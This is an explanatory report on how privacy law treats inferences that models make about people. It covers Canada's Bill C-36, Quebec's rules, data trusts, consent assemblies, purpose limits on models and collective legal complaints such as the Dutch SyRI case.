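Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The definition does not mention inferences, but it is broad enough to include an estimate about a named customer. PIPEDA also does not define "de-identified" or "anonymized", as the law firm Blakes notes in *Third time's the charm*.

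The Canadian government has tried three times in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. The second attempt, Bill C-27, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The bill included a separate law on AI, which would have defined harm as harm to an individual. The third, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), was introduced on 15 June 2026 and does not revive the AI law.

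Under Bill C-36, personal information would expressly include information "that is inferred about the individual". It would also include de-identified information, which cannot be used to identify a person directly but still carries some risk of identification. The bill would not apply to anonymised information, which carries no reasonably foreseeable risk of identification. The law firm Fasken (2026) notes that people would have no right to see, correct or delete their de-identified data. Another firm, Torys (2026), notes that a company would not need consent to anonymise personal information. A shop could therefore anonymise its customers' records and train a model on them without asking the customers, but the model's estimate about a named customer would be personal information.

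The stated purpose of Canada's Bill C-36 refers to the privacy of individuals and mentions no group right. Under the bill, an association could act for people who authorised it in writing, but people who do not know that a model has grouped them are unlikely to do so. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 19 September 2026.

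Quebec has had stricter rules since it reformed its privacy laws in 2021. De-identified information also remains personal information there, but a business may use it for research or statistics without consent. Before treating data as anonymised, an organisation must consider whether someone could use them to infer personal information. This test makes most sense if it covers only inferences about people in the data, because any useful dataset would allow some inferences about people outside it.

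Businesses in Quebec must tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and, on request, explain the main factors behind it. In 2022 the province's privacy regulator examined a school authority's use of an algorithm to estimate which pupils were at risk of dropping out. It decided that the estimates were personal information and that generating them counted as collecting it. By that reasoning, a company that infers a person's illness has collected new personal information.

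### Collective decisions about data

Consent could be more effective if people gave or refused it together. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts, in which people would pool their rights over their data and appoint a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interests. If all 1,000 loyalty-card volunteers belonged to one trust, its trustee could refuse to let the university train a model on their data, or agree only if insurers could never use the model. Members who disagreed could move to another trust. Data trusts could also solve the coordination problem that keeps the price of data low.

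But the trustee would owe this duty only to members. The neighbour would have no say, and the members might profit from selling data that exposed her. Three British pilots that began in 2022, including one for family doctors' patients and another for the town of Brixham, explored how to set up a trust but did not test whether one could prevent harmful predictions.

An expert committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a broader system in 2020. Communities would have had rights to benefit from non-personal data about them, including anonymised data, and to prevent harm from it. A trustee would have exercised these rights, and the committee's first draft suggested the health ministry as trustee for data on diabetes. The committee defined communities broadly enough to include some that exist only online.

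The ministry could represent people with diabetes who do not know one another, which a patients' association has no authority to do. But it could also have its own interests in their data, especially since the proposal was partly meant to give Indian companies access to more data. A revised version let individuals opt out of having their data anonymised, but a few refusals would hardly change a model. People whom a model wrongly classified as diabetic would have had no clear representative. The proposal never became law, and India's 2023 data protection act covers only personal data.

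In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose consent assemblies. A randomly selected panel would hear from people with different interests in a use of data, discuss it, and decide for the wider population whether to consent and on what conditions. Organisers could draw the panel without knowing who belongs to an algorithmic group.

Suppose the shop drew a panel of 100 from all 10,000 of its customers, including the volunteers. On average, the panel would include two people with the condition and six or seven who show the buying pattern, most of them healthy. There would be a 13 per cent chance that nobody on it had the condition. If the panel were drawn only from the volunteers, the neighbour could not be selected. Either way, the panel's decision would bind people who disagreed with it and had no vote, unless they could also refuse individually.

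Kyi and colleagues describe two imagined uses of citizens' panels, one of which is consent to train generative AI. They cite an experiment in which people negotiated their privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, in just over three minutes on average. Similar panels have advised governments, as in Ireland before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Neither the experiment nor these examples show that a panel would protect a small minority well or that companies would follow its decision.

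### Restricting what a model may do

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes limiting an existing model to the purpose for which its developers trained it and collected the data. The paper imagines psychiatric patients who volunteer recordings of their speech to help researchers build a model that detects depression. The model could also be used to screen job applicants. The GDPR might not prevent an employer from obtaining the model if it is anonymous, but the proposal would prohibit the employer from using it.

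A supervisory authority would enforce the limit, so no one would have to speak for the applicants. The limit would protect people with depression and people the model wrongly flagged, including those who never found out. A volunteer who wanted employers to have the model could not waive the limit for everyone else. The authority would need to be able to trace models, and the limit on one model would not stop an employer from training another for recruitment if it could lawfully obtain the data.

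No law contains the full proposal, but parts of it exist. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, so authorities can act against a model as well as the data behind it. The EU's 2025 regulation on sharing health data prohibits anyone who obtains data under it from using that data to make decisions that harm "a group of natural persons", such as raising their insurance premiums. Most of these rules will apply from 2029. It is less clear whether the rules would stop an insurer from using a model that someone else trained on the data.

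Wachter and Mittelstadt's "right to reasonable inferences", proposed in 2019, would cover predictions about a person that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before making such a prediction, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. An insurer, for example, would have to show why indigestion tablets should affect anyone's cover, and justify using a method that is wrong about three of every four people it flags.

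Anyone affected, healthy or ill, could then challenge the inference without joining a collective complaint. But each person would have to discover the inference and have the time to fight it. The EU Court's decisions on credit scoring have strengthened the right to an explanation, but they do not require a company to show beforehand that an inference is reasonable. So there is no direct evidence of how the full right would work.

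### Complaints on behalf of others

An association with lawyers can challenge a system that no individual has the means to investigate. Mühlhoff (2022) wants organisations to be able to exercise data protection rights for the common good. The GDPR already lets member states allow associations to act without instructions from any individual. In C-319/20 (2022), a case that German consumer organisations brought against Facebook's owner, the Court of Justice held that such an association need not name the people affected, and that identifying a category or group of them may be enough. The shoppers above a purchase threshold could be such a group.

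A separate EU directive, which has applied since 2023, allows approved organisations to seek court orders and compensation for consumers. An order to stop an unlawful practice helps everyone affected, including people the model wrongly flagged, whether or not they support the case. For compensation, some countries require people to join a claim, while others include them unless they opt out. In either case, the organisation chooses its priorities, and the people it represents may not have elected it.

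This approach has the best practical evidence. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link official records and flag addresses where welfare or tax fraud seemed likely. It was used mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because nobody could check how the risk model worked. The case protected residents who did not know whether the system had flagged them. But it succeeded because an existing right covered the system. Under the GDPR, an association has little to sue over if a company has only sold an anonymous model or a group profile.

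### What restrictions could cost

Restricting predictions about people who gave no data could seriously harm medicine, since nearly every diagnostic test relies on what doctors have learned from other patients. If a health service could run the loyalty-card model only on people who had agreed in advance, it would miss many who might benefit from an earlier diagnosis. Later models may also work less well for people who refuse, if they differ from those who agree. Kyi and colleagues raise a similar concern about browser tools that reject all tracking.

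This is a strong objection to a general ban on inference, but a weaker one to the proposals above. Purpose limits would allow doctors to use the depression model, and a health service could probably justify a cancer estimate that it used only to offer a check-up. The limits could still delay useful research. If the depression model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, somebody would have to decide whether using it for that was a new purpose. A broadly defined purpose such as "health" would let the research continue, but might also allow a health insurer to use the model.

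Investigators sometimes need to infer sensitive facts to uncover discrimination. American law generally prevents car lenders from asking borrowers about their race, so in 2013 federal authorities estimated race from borrowers' names and addresses. They concluded that the lender Ally had allowed dealers to charge minority borrowers more. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million to borrowers. The estimates, however, were much less reliable for deciding which individuals should receive the money. A ban on inferring ethnicity would have made the investigation much harder. To address this problem, the EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.
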